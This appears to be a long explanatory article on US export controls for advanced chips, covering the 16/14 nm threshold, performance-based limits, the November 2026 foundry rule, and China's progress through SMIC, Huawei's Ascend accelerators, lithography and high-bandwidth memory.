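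Until then, a foundry or an approved packaging company could confirm that a chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors and deliver it without a licence. *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer, describes which communications chips had relied on this exemption. Most premium phone processors are made at 3 to 7 nm and are below the transistor limit. DSPs for optical modules from 400 gigabits to 1.6 terabits per second have only a few billion transistors, but they use 7 and 5 nm processes, so they lose the exemption too. Some fast switch chips are in a similar position.

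TSMC has told its staff to halt the affected orders unless the customer obtains an American licence, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Without a licence, these customers can generally use only 28 and 40 nm. Those nodes are of little use for a fast optical DSP, which would overheat its module even at 16 nm.

Many designers of phone and tablet chips have avoided the worst effects of the new rule because they asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to classify their chips as unrestricted after an earlier rule in January 2025. ASR Microelectronics, which makes wireless modems, told investors on the day the new rule took effect that foundries could still make its classified chips normally. New designs are more exposed to the rule. *中国メーカー独自SoC「玄戒O3」に危機？* (2026), from the Japanese technology blog すまほん!!, names the XRING O3, a processor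 designed by the phone maker Xiaomi, as one that may need permission.

The government will probably approve most consumer chips. An industry source quoted by the Financial Times expected licences for phone processors but warned that delays could seriously disrupt production (박, 2026, *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*). A delay of a few months could make a phone maker miss its launch date in the first half of 2027. Moving to a Chinese foundry would be no quicker, because the designer would have to redo the layout and most of the advanced capacity for that period is already booked.

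Phone makers that buy finished processors from Qualcomm or Taiwan's MediaTek avoid the problem because the rule depends on where the designer is based. Chinese makers of optical modules can also keep buying DSPs from Marvell and Broadcom. For communications chips, the rule may therefore initially send Chinese customers back to American and Taiwanese designers and away from the Chinese companies that were trying to replace them.

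## Why do export controls draw the line at 16/14 nanometres?

The November 2026 rule affects phone chips because it starts from the manufacturing node, regardless of a chip's purpose. US regulators first used the 16/14 nm line in October 2022. Foundries switched to FinFET transistors at that node, so an inspector can identify it by transistor type without relying on a company's node names. A factory that can make chips at this node also owns most of the equipment needed for 7 nm. Regulators set separate limits on a chip's computing power, but a foundry often cannot check that power, so in 2025 they began using the node to help enforce those limits.

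### From 10 nm to 16/14 nm

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drew an earlier line at 10 nm in December 2020, when it added SMIC to the Entity List, citing its links to Chinese military companies. Suppliers need a licence to sell American technology to organisations on this list. For SMIC, BIS would refuse licences by default only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and would judge all other applications case by case.

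Little equipment other than EUV scanners fits that description, because the machines that make 7 nm chips can also make 28 nm ones. Documents released by a congressional committee show that between November 2020 and April 2021 BIS approved more than nine in ten licence applications from SMIC's suppliers. The 188 approved licences were worth nearly $42 billion, although suppliers do not always ship everything a licence allows.

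In October 2022 BIS began to control supplies based on what the receiving factory makes. According to BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), suppliers would need a licence for items going to any factory in China that made logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. BIS would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for foreign-owned ones. Americans would also need a licence to help any of these factories.

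| Date | Threshold | What it governs | Government's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 10 nm and below | Supplies to SMIC | SMIC's military links |
| August 2022 | 28 nm and older | Expansion in China by companies that accept US subsidies | Keep subsidised companies from building advanced factories in China |
| October 2022 | 16/14 nm logic, 18 nm DRAM, 128-layer flash | Supplies to factories in China | Weapons, military decisions and surveillance |
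| January 2025 | 16/14 nm logic | Chips that foundries and packaging companies ship | Designers can misstate a chip's performance |
| November 2026 | 16/14 nm logic, with fewer exemptions | Chips for designers in China and some other countries | Oversight of companies that use foundries in third countries |

In its 2022 announcement, BIS explained why it wanted to restrict advanced chips, but not why it chose 16/14 nm. The most likely reason is that 16/14 nm and 7 nm chips are made with much of the same equipment. If BIS had drawn the line at 7 nm, Chinese companies could have bought unrestricted 16/14 nm equipment and had nearly everything they needed to make 7 nm chips.

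SMIC had been making 14 nm chips since 2019, so the new line was meant to push the company back as well as stop it advancing. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

### The legal definition of the node

The regulation covers logic chips "using a non-planar transistor architecture" or with a production node of "16/14 nanometers or less". Meeting either condition is enough. The regulation defines the node by reference to the "Node Range" figure in *More Moore*, the 2016 industry roadmap. *More Moore* labels the 2015 generation "16/14" and gives it a gate pitch of 70 nm and a metal pitch of 56 nm. *More Moore* also acknowledges that manufacturers had no consensus on naming nodes.

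The condition about transistor shape makes up for much of this vagueness, because a manufacturer cannot escape the rule by renaming its 14 nm FinFET process "17 nm". Intel's 22 nm process falls under the rule because it uses FinFETs, while TSMC's 20 nm process, which uses planar transistors, does not.

A line at 7 nm would not match a clear change in technology, because 10 nm and 7 nm chips both use FinFETs and only some 7 nm processes use EUV lithography.

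### Memory chips and subsidised factories

BIS replaced its DRAM threshold in December 2024. Under BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), DRAM counts as advanced if its memory cell is smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if it stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. A standard DRAM cell covers six squares with sides equal to the half-pitch, so at the old threshold

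cell area = 6 × (18 nm)² = 1,944 square nanometres, or 0.0019 square micrometres

The new cell size is therefore almost exactly the old line, in a form that a laboratory can measure on a finished chip.

Six weeks later BIS lowered the density threshold to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. If memory cells fill the same share of the die, that corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nm, so the new threshold covers older DRAM. BIS also added dies with more than 3,000 vertical connections through the silicon, the kind used in high-bandwidth memory.

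The 28 nm line comes from the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States. A company that accepts the money may not significantly expand its chipmaking in China for ten years. The Act makes exceptions for "legacy" chips, which for logic means the 28 nm generation or older, so companies could keep running their older factories there.

In 2023 the Commerce Department described the 28 nm generation as having planar gates at least 28 nm long, although node names had stopped matching gate lengths long before. Planar chips at 22 and 20 nm are too advanced to count as legacy chips under the CHIPS Act, but they fall short of the 16/14 nm threshold for export controls.

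### Dutch and Japanese equipment controls

The Netherlands and Japan control equipment by its technical properties rather than by node. Since September 2023, Dutch exporters have needed a licence for immersion scanners that can align one pattern with the next to within 1.5 nm. The limit is on alignment because multiple patterning depends on it. A limit on minimum half-pitch would not distinguish between ASML's immersion scanners, which all have roughly the same one.

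This limit covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later models. It left out the NXT:1980Di, which has an alignment error of about 1.6 nm and can make 7 nm chips. The United States responded with a limit of 2.4 nm for scanners going to advanced Chinese factories, and in September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licensing to the models covered by the US limit.

Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list in July 2023, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. Exporters need individual licences to ship this equipment to China and most other countries, but not to about 40 friendly ones.

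A toolmaker can check its own machine's alignment error more easily than it can find out what a customer's factory produces. But a scanner accurate enough for 7 nm is also useful at 28 nm, so controls based on alignment error affect both kinds of production. The American approach lets a supplier keep serving a 28 nm factory, provided it can be sure that the factory makes nothing more advanced. A company with 28 nm and 14 nm lines therefore has a reason to put them in separate buildings.

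### Lines based on performance

The October 2022 rules also restricted finished chips, whatever their node. A chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions: a computing score of at least 4,800, and links to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second. The score is now called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

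For the A100, this gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the line. Multiplying by the number of bits makes different formats comparable, so the H100 scores about 15,800 whether the calculation uses its 16-bit speed of 989 or its 8-bit speed of 1,979. Speeds that depend on sparsity do not count.

Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the A100's full computing speed but slower links, at 400 gigabytes per second. BIS then found that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. In October 2023 BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition about links and added a second measure:

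performance density = TPP / area of the chip's non-planar logic dies in square millimetres

A data-centre chip now faces the strictest controls if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. A lower tier covers somewhat weaker chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

The density test makes it harder for designers to avoid the TPP limit by dividing a chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia split the A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and an area of 275 square millimetres. Their performance density would be 6.0, the same as the A100's, so the strictest controls would still apply. If Nvidia split it into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248 and fall outside the controls.

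Only dies with non-planar transistors count towards the area. Without this condition, a designer could reduce the density of one of the three smaller chips from 6.0 to 4.4 by packaging it with 100 square millimetres of cheap 28 nm silicon. A designer can still reduce the density by adding a cheap 16 nm die, which counts because it has FinFETs. A chip made entirely at 28 nm has no area to count, so only the TPP limit of 4,800 can apply to it.

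| Chip | Node | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Strictest tier in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 12 nm | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | No |
| Groq's first chip | 14 nm | 6,000 | 725 | 8.3 | Yes |
| Nvidia A100 | 7 nm | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Nvidia H20 | 5 nm family | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | No |
| Nvidia H100 | 5 nm family | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes |

A chip's node is a poor predictor of these scores. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, uses a newer node than the A100 but is less than half as fast, because Nvidia disabled much of the processor. Its scores fall just below both parts of the lower tier. Groq, an American company, got a TPP of 6,000 from a 14 nm chip by designing it for a narrow range of AI work.

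Designers can easily adjust a chip to stay below a performance limit, so BIS has had to keep adding restrictions. In December 2024 it introduced a limit for high-bandwidth memory, as Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes. The limit is set on how much data a memory stack can transfer per second per unit of area. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a licence.

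Performance limits are also easy to relax. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The policy covers Nvidia's H200, which has more than three times the TPP of the A100.

### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

Performance limits work well when Nvidia sells its own chips, because Nvidia knows how fast they are. A foundry making a chip for another company may have to rely on what the customer says about its performance. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die made by TSMC, which had been barred from making Huawei's designs since 2020.

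TSMC notified the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer that had ordered a chip matching the one in Huawei's product. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later reported that government officials estimated Huawei had obtained more than two million of these dies. At two dies per accelerator, that is enough for more than one million accelerators, over five times as many as the earlier example training run would need.

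In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to catch orders for restricted chips by telling foundries to investigate any order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. In its January 2025 foundry rule, BIS acknowledged that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. For example, Nvidia's A100 has 54.2 billion transistors. A version with 49 billion and the same performance density of 6.0 would have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 4,500, so it would face the strictest controls without triggering the warning.

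A customer could also order a bare die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into something more powerful. Contracts sometimes forbid the foundry from examining the design, and even with the design file, a chip's performance can be hard to judge.

The agency therefore wanted measures that manufacturers could check themselves. It chose the node, "which is immediately verifiable by the foundry", and the number of transistors, which the foundry and the packaging company can work out together.

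### The 30-billion-transistor test

Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry or packaging company must presume that any logic chip at 16/14 nm or below is a restricted data-centre chip. But a chip intended for other uses can avoid the licence requirement if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* points out.

The manufacturer could overcome the presumption in three ways:

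- The designer was "approved" or "authorised". The original approved list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek, and none from mainland China.
- The foundry packaged the chip itself, outside China, and confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies confirmed the same thing.

Authorised status is a temporary arrangement for designers in Taiwan and allied countries. They must give the foundry information about themselves, and the foundry passes this to the US government every quarter. They had until April 2026 to apply for approved status, but BIS (2026) extended the deadline to 31 December 2026. A company that applies can keep its authorised status for 180 days.

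For the 30-billion test, the manufacturer multiplies the area of each die by the transistor density of the process and adds up the results, rather than counting the actual transistors. The table shows how large a single die can be before it reaches the limit, using the densities given earlier for TSMC's processes.

| Node | Density (million per mm²) | Area with 30 billion transistors (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
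| 16 nm | about 31 | about 950 |
| 7 nm | 91 | 330 |
| 5 nm | 138 | 218 |
| 2 nm | 313 | 96 |

A single-die chip made at 16 nm cannot exceed the rule's transistor limit, because the die would have to be larger than a scanner can expose. A phone processor of 100 square millimetres made at 2 nm does exceed it. To allow for this, the rule raises the limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

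Some powerful AI chips also pass the transistor-count test. A 7 nm die of 329 square millimetres with the A100's performance density would have a TPP of almost 2,000, which would put it in the most restricted group. Groq's 14 nm chip has only 26.8 billion transistors. Passing the test removes only the presumption that such a chip is restricted, and does not make it legal to export. But a foundry that relied on the transistor count would have no reason to check whether the chip is restricted on other grounds.

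### What changed on 19 November 2026

The new rule stopped certain designers from using the transistor count in either way. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) lists them as companies located in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Russia and other countries of concern, or Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The rule includes the last five countries because Chinese companies could set up subsidiaries there and order AI chips with transistor counts just below the limit.

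These designers can now overcome the presumption only by becoming approved. A company from Singapore can apply, but a Chinese company cannot, because BIS thinks Chinese companies could be pressured to give foundries false information. A foundry that makes a Chinese company's chip therefore needs an export licence, unless BIS has already classified the chip as unrestricted. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the change gives the US government oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

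The same rule limits rented computing by performance. According to Morrison Foerster, chips need a licence if they are going to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with a combined TPP of more than 12 million. That equals about 760 H100s, which would take more than 50 years to complete the earlier example run. A performance limit is practical here because the operator of a data centre knows which chips it owns.

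In response, TSMC did more than stop unlicensed orders at 16 nm and below. Chinese designers can generally still use its 28 and 40 nm processes, but only for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging, according to The Straits Times. TSMC also wants to know more about its customers' owners, packaging companies and shipping routes, even when an order comes through a subsidiary in Europe or the United States.

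Samsung has paused some shipments too. 박 cites a Financial Times report that names Baidu's chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance as Samsung's Chinese customers, but nobody has confirmed how many shipments stopped.

### Objections to the line

Node names are imprecise, but this is less of a problem for a threshold at 16/14 nm than at other nodes, because the change in transistor shape there settles most doubtful cases. A foundry also always knows which process it used. A toolmaker has more difficulty because it has to judge a customer's factory from outside.

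The complaint that the line covers too much is stronger. Morales (2026) points out in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that these nodes are about a decade old and that the new rule threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars. Removing the transistor test also has its broadest effect where the risk is lowest. At 16 nm, every single-die chip could pass the test, but now all such chips from affected designers are initially treated as suspected AI chips.

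BIS can reply that the transistor test was letting AI chips through. A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers were still using TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November, though Reuters could not verify under what arrangements. Some of those chips may have been legal, since a slow enough AI chip needs no licence. But the calculations above show that a small die can exceed the performance limits, and a buyer can connect many small dies. BIS can also license harmless chips individually, although its delays may make a phone maker miss a product launch.

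The controls also look inconsistent. A Chinese company may get permission to import an H200, which has a TPP of 15,824, while a Chinese designer needs a licence to have a television chip made at 16 nm. The two policies make sense together only if the United States wants to slow the growth of China's chip designers as well as limit the country's computing power. The H200 policy keeps Chinese customers dependent on Nvidia, and the foundry rule denies Chinese designers the factories they need to compete with Nvidia.

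Strict controls therefore encourage substitution, which is the third problem. Chip designers that lose access to TSMC have more reason to pay to redo their layouts for a Chinese foundry, and their orders help that foundry improve its process. Chinese factories likewise have more reason to buy Chinese equipment. Supporters of the controls reply that China was already pursuing self-sufficiency and that its foundries have little advanced capacity to spare. This argument is good for the next year or two but gets weaker as those foundries expand.

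A narrower rule could reduce the harm to ordinary products. BIS could restore the transistor test for chips at 16 to 12 nm that have no high-bandwidth memory, and keep the stricter treatment for 7 nm and below. Most television and car chips at the older nodes would then need no licence. But an efficient 14 nm AI chip like Groq's, which also has no high-bandwidth memory, might not need one either. BIS would have to decide whether a Chinese company could make enough such chips to matter.

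## How far has China moved below the line?

Whether Chinese companies can make enough AI chips to matter depends mainly on SMIC. It was already making 14 nm chips when the United States drew its line in October 2022, and it has since reached roughly the density of TSMC's 6 nm process of 2020. Huawei can now sell premium phones and AI accelerators with Chinese-made processors. But it supplies far less computing power than Nvidia, and most of the accelerators it sold up to 2025 probably contained dies from TSMC.

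### SMIC's four processes

SMIC stopped using nanometre names after 14 nm and calls its later processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. Outsiders learn about them mainly from laboratories that buy products containing the chips and take the chips apart.

| Process | First known product | Laboratory | Density (million per mm²) | Closest TSMC process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm | Huawei Kirin 710A phone processor, 2020 | TechInsights | about 33 | 16 nm (2015) |
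| N+1 | MinerVa Bitcoin miner, identified in 2022 | TechInsights | 89 | 7 nm (2018) |
| N+2 | Huawei Kirin 9000S phone processor, 2023 | TechInsights | about 93 | 7 nm (2018) |
| N+3 | Huawei Kirin 9030 phone processor, 2025 | TechInsights, SemiAnalysis | 113 | 6 nm (2020) |

SMIC began volume production at 14 nm in late 2019. Huawei then moved a mid-range phone processor from TSMC's 12 nm process to SMIC's 14 nm process, as PhoneArena's *The 14nm Kirin 710A is SMIC's first chip made for Huawei* reports. The table's 14 nm density is estimated from SMIC's claim, reported in AnandTech's *SMIC N+1*, that N+1 reduces logic area by up to 63 per cent. If N+1 has 89 million transistors per square millimetre, the 14 nm process has about 89 × 0.37 = 33 million.

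TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* revealed that N+1 was in commercial use. A Bitcoin miner is an easy first product because it repeats one small circuit many times and needs little memory. SMIC had insisted that N+1 was not a 7 nm process, and its gates and wires were as far apart as those in TSMC's 10 nm process. But SMIC used shorter cells and packed them closer together. Jones (2022) therefore judged it a 7 nm-class process in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, but suspected that SMIC had kept the gates far apart because it was struggling with performance.

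N+2 appeared in August 2023 in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, whose processor combines logic, memory and a modem. Its density follows from N+3's, because the two processes differ mainly in gate pitch (63 and 57 nm) and cell height (252 and 228 nm):

N+2 density = 113.4 × (57 × 228) / (63 × 252) = 93 million per square millimetre

heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* repeats a common view that N+2 closely copies TSMC's 7 nm process. The densities are almost the same, but TSMC's gates are 57 nm apart, so N+2 is at least not an exact copy.

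The most detailed public study of N+3 is *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a SemiAnalysis report by Ahmad and Wagner (2026). It compares a Kirin 9030 Pro with a cheap MediaTek phone chip from TSMC's 6 nm line. SMIC's process is about 5 per cent denser, at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre against 107.7 million. SMIC reaches this density by making its finest wires at a pitch of 32.5 nm, which requires quadruple patterning, whereas TSMC's pitch of about 40 nm needs only double patterning.

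SMIC's wires are also finer than the 36 nm wires in Intel's latest laptop processors, made on 18A, but that does not make N+3 the better process. Intel puts the power wiring on the back of the chip, so it can space the front wires more widely, and 18A's compact cells are much denser than SMIC's. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) likewise found that N+3 falls well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

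Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could go further without EUV. They estimate that a future "N+4" could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, if SMIC used quadruple patterning on more layers. An "N+5" with some wiring on the back of the chip might reach 164 million. These are engineering estimates, not SMIC's announced plans, and each step would cost more and leave less room for error.

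### Huawei's phone chips since 2023

The Kirin 9000S measures 107 square millimetres, according to TechInsights, only 2 per cent more than its predecessor from TSMC's 5 nm line. Because the 9000S uses a less dense process in almost the same area, Huawei had to drop one of the larger AI cores. The Kirin 9010 and 9020 of 2024 stayed on N+2. Huawei made the 9020 about 15 per cent larger than the 9010 to fit more on-chip memory, Wccftech reports.

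Huawei's Kirin 9030 moved to N+3 in 2025. Ahmad and Wagner liken the Pro version's performance to that of three-year-old Android flagships, but its efficiency is further behind. Huawei's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's current low-power core does 20 per cent more work on 1 watt. Part of the gap comes from Huawei's circuit design. Apple's M1 of 2020, made at 5 nm, is 57 per cent faster than Huawei's core at similar power, more than the difference in node alone would explain.

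The Kirin 9050 Pro, released in September 2026, is Huawei's first folded chip, with circuits divided between two stacked dies. Geekerwan, a Chinese hardware channel, had a laboratory cut one open. According to Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, Geekerwan attributes the upper die to N+3 and the lower one, which holds most of the cache memory, to N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. Each die covers about 121 square millimetres, so the chip needs 241 square millimetres of silicon, compared with about 140 for the Kirin 9030 Pro. Huawei uses it only in its most expensive models.

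IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports that the brokerage Bernstein thinks the new chip has cut Apple's lead in phone processors from about four years to three. Companies with better nodes can stack dies too. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that, by Huawei's method of counting, an AMD accelerator with 2 nm silicon on top of 3 nm silicon already has 460 million transistors per square millimetre, more than Huawei plans to reach by 2031.

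### How many Ascends, and whose dies?

Estimates of Huawei's accelerator output differ widely. SemiAnalysis models the supply of dies, factory capacity and memory. The Decoder reports SemiAnalysis' estimates for 2024 and 2025, and a summary of the firm's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) gives the forecast for 2026. Particle.news relays Bloomberg's report on Huawei's production plans. The market research firm IDC counts shipments within China, and *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) gives its figures.

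| Period | Ascend accelerators | Source | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 | SemiAnalysis | Estimate |
| 2025 | 805,000 | SemiAnalysis | Forecast made that September |
| 2026 | about 300,000 | SemiAnalysis | Forecast if memory ran short |
| 2026 | about 600,000 (910C only) | Bloomberg | Huawei's reported target |
| First half of 2026 | 572,000 | IDC | Shipments in China |

By IDC's count, Huawei shipped almost twice as many accelerators in six months as SemiAnalysis expected for the whole year. IDC may include smaller chips that the forecast left out. Huawei said in 2025 that it had developed its own high-bandwidth memory for the Ascend 950, so it may also have obtained more memory than SemiAnalysis thought possible. Either way, SemiAnalysis's forecast of a collapse in output looks wrong.

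These totals do not show how many accelerators SMIC could have supplied alone. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC before the supply stopped, well above the two million that US officials mentioned to CSIS. An Ascend 910B has one such die and a 910C has two. If every accelerator in 2024 was a 910B and every one in 2025 a 910C, Huawei needed

507,000 + 2 × 805,000 = 2.1 million dies

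The TSMC stock could therefore have covered both years, with almost 800,000 dies left over for 2026. If the CSIS figure is right, the stock would have run out around the end of 2025. SMIC made some Ascend dies in this period, but a TechInsights teardown found TSMC dies in the 910C, and older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Both Korean companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the US rules of 2020.

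The first half of 2026 is harder to interpret. Huawei planned to release the Ascend 950PR in the first quarter, and a new design cannot use dies made for an older one. But the 910C was still in production, and SemiAnalysis had expected the stock of TSMC dies to last until about the middle of the year.

### Wafers and yield

In 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nm and below as 45,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, and thought Ascend production would need at most 20,000 of them. The number of accelerators these wafers could supply depends on yield, which SMIC does not publish.

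In the earlier yield example, a troubled process produced about 1.2 perfect accelerator dies per wafer, or 24 usable ones with faulty cores switched off. At 20,000 wafers a month, that is between 290,000 and 5.8 million dies a year. Bloomberg reported that Huawei might make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, which is fewer than seven per wafer at that volume. Unless Huawei gets far fewer than 20,000 wafers a month, either its yields are poor or a lack of memory keeps it from using all the dies it could make.

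TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) expects poor yields to keep N+3 unsuitable for large AI dies because the process is new and depends on DUV lithography. A person in the supply chain of Chinese AI chipmakers told Economic Observer that yields on advanced processes are now close to ideal for small chips but will take time to improve for large ones. SemiAnalysis, however, expected memory to limit Huawei more than SMIC's output would. These views are compatible if Huawei makes most of its accelerators on N+2, which has been in production for longer.

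SMIC's factories ran at 97.3 per cent of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, leaving little to spare. They can process the equivalent of 1.12 million 200 mm wafers a month, or about 500,000 wafers of 300 mm. If advanced capacity is still near 50,000 of the larger wafers, it is about a tenth of the total. An analyst quoted by Economic Observer says customers have already booked nearly all of China's advanced capacity for the first half of 2027, and expects substantial new capacity only in the second half.

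SMIC is no longer the only manufacturer to watch. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group, China's second-largest foundry, because the government told it to. Huawei is also expanding its factories. In 2025, SemiAnalysis thought they could match SMIC's capacity within a year. That forecast may have been too optimistic, but sanctions aimed at SMIC alone will have less effect as other factories adopt the same processes.

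### Huawei's roadmap against Nvidia's

Huawei originally planned to release the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028, according to Caixin Global. The 960DT, the version for training and text generation, is now due in the first quarter of 2027. The 960PR, for processing users' input, should follow in the third quarter, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026). Huawei has promised a new chip every year until 2029.

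The speeds in the table are Huawei's own figures, from the 2025 roadmap in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. The last two columns compare each chip with the fastest Nvidia accelerator from the earlier comparison that is likely to be on sale at the time.

| Huawei chip | Date | 8-bit speed (petaflops) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Nvidia chip | Nvidia's 8-bit advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1 | 1.6 | B200 | 4.5× |
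| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 4.0 | Rubin | 17.5× |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 9.6 | Rubin | 8.8× |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 4 | 14.4 | – | – |

The 960DT will be about as fast at 8 bits as Nvidia's H100 of 2022, and the 970 will be slightly slower than the B200 of 2024, so Huawei is four to five years behind in arithmetic speed. It is closer in memory bandwidth, where the 960's planned figure is higher than the B200's but half of Rubin's. Nvidia has announced a faster version of Rubin for 2027, so its lead that year may be larger than the table shows.

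Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until 2030. It estimates that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will together provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's. An earlier launch date for the 960DT does little to change that, because Huawei may have only small quantities of it at first.

### Lithography machines

SMIC bought many of its immersion scanners from ASML before Dutch licensing covered the models that can make 7 nm chips. SemiAnalysis complained in 2025 that SMIC and the memory maker CXMT had already received equipment worth tens of billions of dollars and still depended on foreign suppliers for some chemicals and materials.

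Scanners also need spare parts, software and regular adjustment. A ban on new sales prevents SMIC from expanding, whereas a complete ban on servicing would gradually reduce its existing output. Multiple patterning would worsen the loss because it relies on precise alignment.

Chinese toolmakers can replace part of this equipment. Naura sells machines for etching and deposition, and Huawei has backed a toolmaker called SiCarrier. SMEE, China's leading lithography supplier, claims that its "dry" scanners have processed more than 10 million wafers on production lines, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. A dry scanner has no water under its lens, so even with 193 nm light, the smallest pitch it can print in one exposure is about 108 nm, compared with 80 nm for an immersion scanner. SMEE's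 machines can print the coarser layers and free SMIC's imported scanners for the finest ones, but they cannot replace those scanners.

A Chinese EUV scanner would change more. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even that may be optimistic for volume production, since ASML needed many years to turn its prototypes into reliable machines. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the telecommunications analyst Xiang Ligang, usually confident about China's chip industry, still named the most advanced lithography machines as a bottleneck.

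Equipment delays are also slowing SMIC. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that popular equipment now takes 16 to 24 months to arrive because so many companies are expanding at once. As a result, SMIC's capital spending fell to $1.09 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate it would spend about $4.4 billion a year, roughly a fourteenth of TSMC's capital budget.

### High-bandwidth memory

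The analyst Lin Meibing, who described the shortage of advanced capacity, considers memory an even tighter limit on Chinese AI chips. Foreign manufacturers have sold nearly all their 2027 output of HBM3E, the type in many current accelerators, to Nvidia and cloud companies outside China. They are also making less of the previous generation, HBM3.

Huawei has also relied on a stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to SemiAnalysis figures cited in Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply*, Chinese companies accumulated 11.4 million HBM stacks from Samsung before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Each Huawei 910C accelerator uses eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.4 million accelerators.

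CXMT is the most likely domestic replacement. Ahmad and Wagner found its ordinary phone memory in a version of the Kirin 9030, packaged in November 2025. The memory stores about 0.3 gigabits per square millimetre, well above the 0.20 at which US rules treat DRAM as advanced, so China has passed the memory line as well as the logic line. But phone memory lacks the dense vertical wiring of high-bandwidth memory, so it is only indirect evidence that CXMT can make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities.

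### Did the controls speed China up or slow it down?

Those who think the controls hastened self-sufficiency can point to the Chinese market. IDC found that Nvidia's share of data-centre AI chips there fell to 34 per cent in the first half of 2026, as its shipments dropped by 44 per cent to 678,000. Huawei had 28 per cent. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers should gain more. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen model on chips it designed itself, and the chip designer MetaX says an entirely Chinese supply chain makes its C600. Before the controls, these companies could buy better chips from Nvidia or manufacture at TSMC, so they had less reason to put up with a domestic supplier's problems.

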